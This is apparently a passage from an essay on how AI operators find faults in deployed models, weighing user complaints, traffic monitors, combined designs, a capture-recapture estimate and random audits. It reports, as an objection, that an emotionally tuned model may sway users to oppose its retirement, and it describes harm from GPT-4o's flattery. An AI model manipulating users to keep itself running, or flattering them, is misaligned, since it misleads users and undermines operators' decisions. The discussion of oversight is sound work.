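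One reason not to defer to the users who post most is that they may not represent everyone affected. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts that Lai studied. People who had been harmed by GPT-4o's flattery, or who preferred GPT-5, had little reason to post under #keep4o. An operator that went by the volume of posts would give the most influence to the people with the most time to post. Keeping an old model is also worse for everyone else, since OpenAI said that retiring GPT-4o allowed the company to focus on the models most people use.

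But a small group can be right about its own losses, and each member may lose more than each of the other users gains. More than half of the accounts in Lai's study posted only once, so the protest did not come only from a few enthusiasts. The operator can survey a random sample of current and former users to find out how many people a change hurts and how badly.

A more troubling objection is that the fault may be what causes users to protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) similarly suggests that users' attachment may keep such systems running longer than is technically optimal. If people are attached to a chatbot because it agrees with everything they say, their wish to keep it is poor evidence that it is good for them.

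This is a serious objection, but an operator could use it to dismiss anyone who complains about losing a product they love. It is also much less convincing when applied to people who needed GPT-4o for work. The operator also has an interest in retiring the old model, because running fewer models costs less. Before it overrides users for their own good, it should have evidence that doesn't depend on their attachment to the model or on its own finances, such as outside clinicians' assessments of real conversations.

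I think the operator should normally believe people about what a change has done to them, but should not let the number of complaints decide what happens to everyone. When interests conflict, a named person should decide, publish the reasons, and say who will be worse off. Much of the anger in August was about the lack of warning and choice, and OpenAI could have given people both without keeping GPT-4o forever. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

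### Combining the two

Staff can use reports to write a criterion for finding other people affected by the same fault. In the hypothetical example, the fault has affected about 500 people by the time five reports arrive. A criterion with 50% sensitivity, run on the stored conversations, would find about 250 of the 500, most of whom never complained, and the operator could then correct their cases too. At the same false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 25,000 conversations without the fault, so staff would have to narrow the criterion first, using the reported cases to check that it still detects the fault.

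Anthropic did something similar when it added a test for unexpected characters after users saw them. But many complaints should not become monitoring criteria. The user in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study who wanted a vegan recipe needs a personal setting, because a monitor that flagged every recipe with cheese would be wrong for most people.

Hyperscribe is the fullest combined design with published results. Canvas Medical added technical monitoring and cost tracking to the clinicians' comments and marking criteria, and ran the whole system in live use, which shows that the combination is practical. Shah and colleagues did not compare it with reports alone or monitoring alone, so their results don't show that it found more faults or found them sooner. Their clinicians also had trouble turning some judgements into criteria, especially judgements about treatment plans, and one said the results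 tended to be "very generic". Comments from people using the notes remain useful for those judgements.

Suppose the operator asks every user flagged by the monitor that scans all traffic whether something went wrong. About 5,050 people a day would see the question, and 50 of them would have encountered the fault. If a fifth of those 50 answered, the operator would get ten reports a day in addition to the one it gets now. Staff would also have far fewer flags to check if most of the other 5,000 people said that nothing was wrong or ignored the question.

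Nobody seems to have published a trial of this design for an AI system. The design would do little for a man who enjoys hearing that he is a chosen one, because he would say that everything was fine. When the monitor finds harm to an outsider, the operator has to contact that person or organisation, as OpenAI did when it emailed the Australian government about the Medicare break-in.

*Estimating what both miss.* Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some and seeing how many of a later catch carry the mark. An operator can treat reports and flags in the same way:

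estimated faults = true reports × true flags / faults found by both.

If the operator in the example monitored all traffic for 30 days, there would be 3,000 faults, 1,500 true flags and 30 reports. If 15 of the reported faults also had flags, the estimated number of faults would be 30 × 1,500 / 15 = 3,000, the correct total. But people may report mainly the blatant faults, which the monitor also tends to catch. If 27 of the 30 had flags, the estimate would fall to about 1,670, and the operator would overlook almost half of the faults. The estimate also excludes faults that neither method can find.

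A random audit avoids this error because reviewers also examine interactions that nobody reported and no monitor flagged. It has also been tested the most directly of the three designs, in the audit of three commercial AI scribes. The scribes' errors were common enough to show up in a few hundred notes. Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, nearly three times what Hyperscribe's clinicians spent on their criteria. An operator worried about rare faults would do better to audit more heavily where a mistake would be most dangerous, such as in notes that change a patient's medication.
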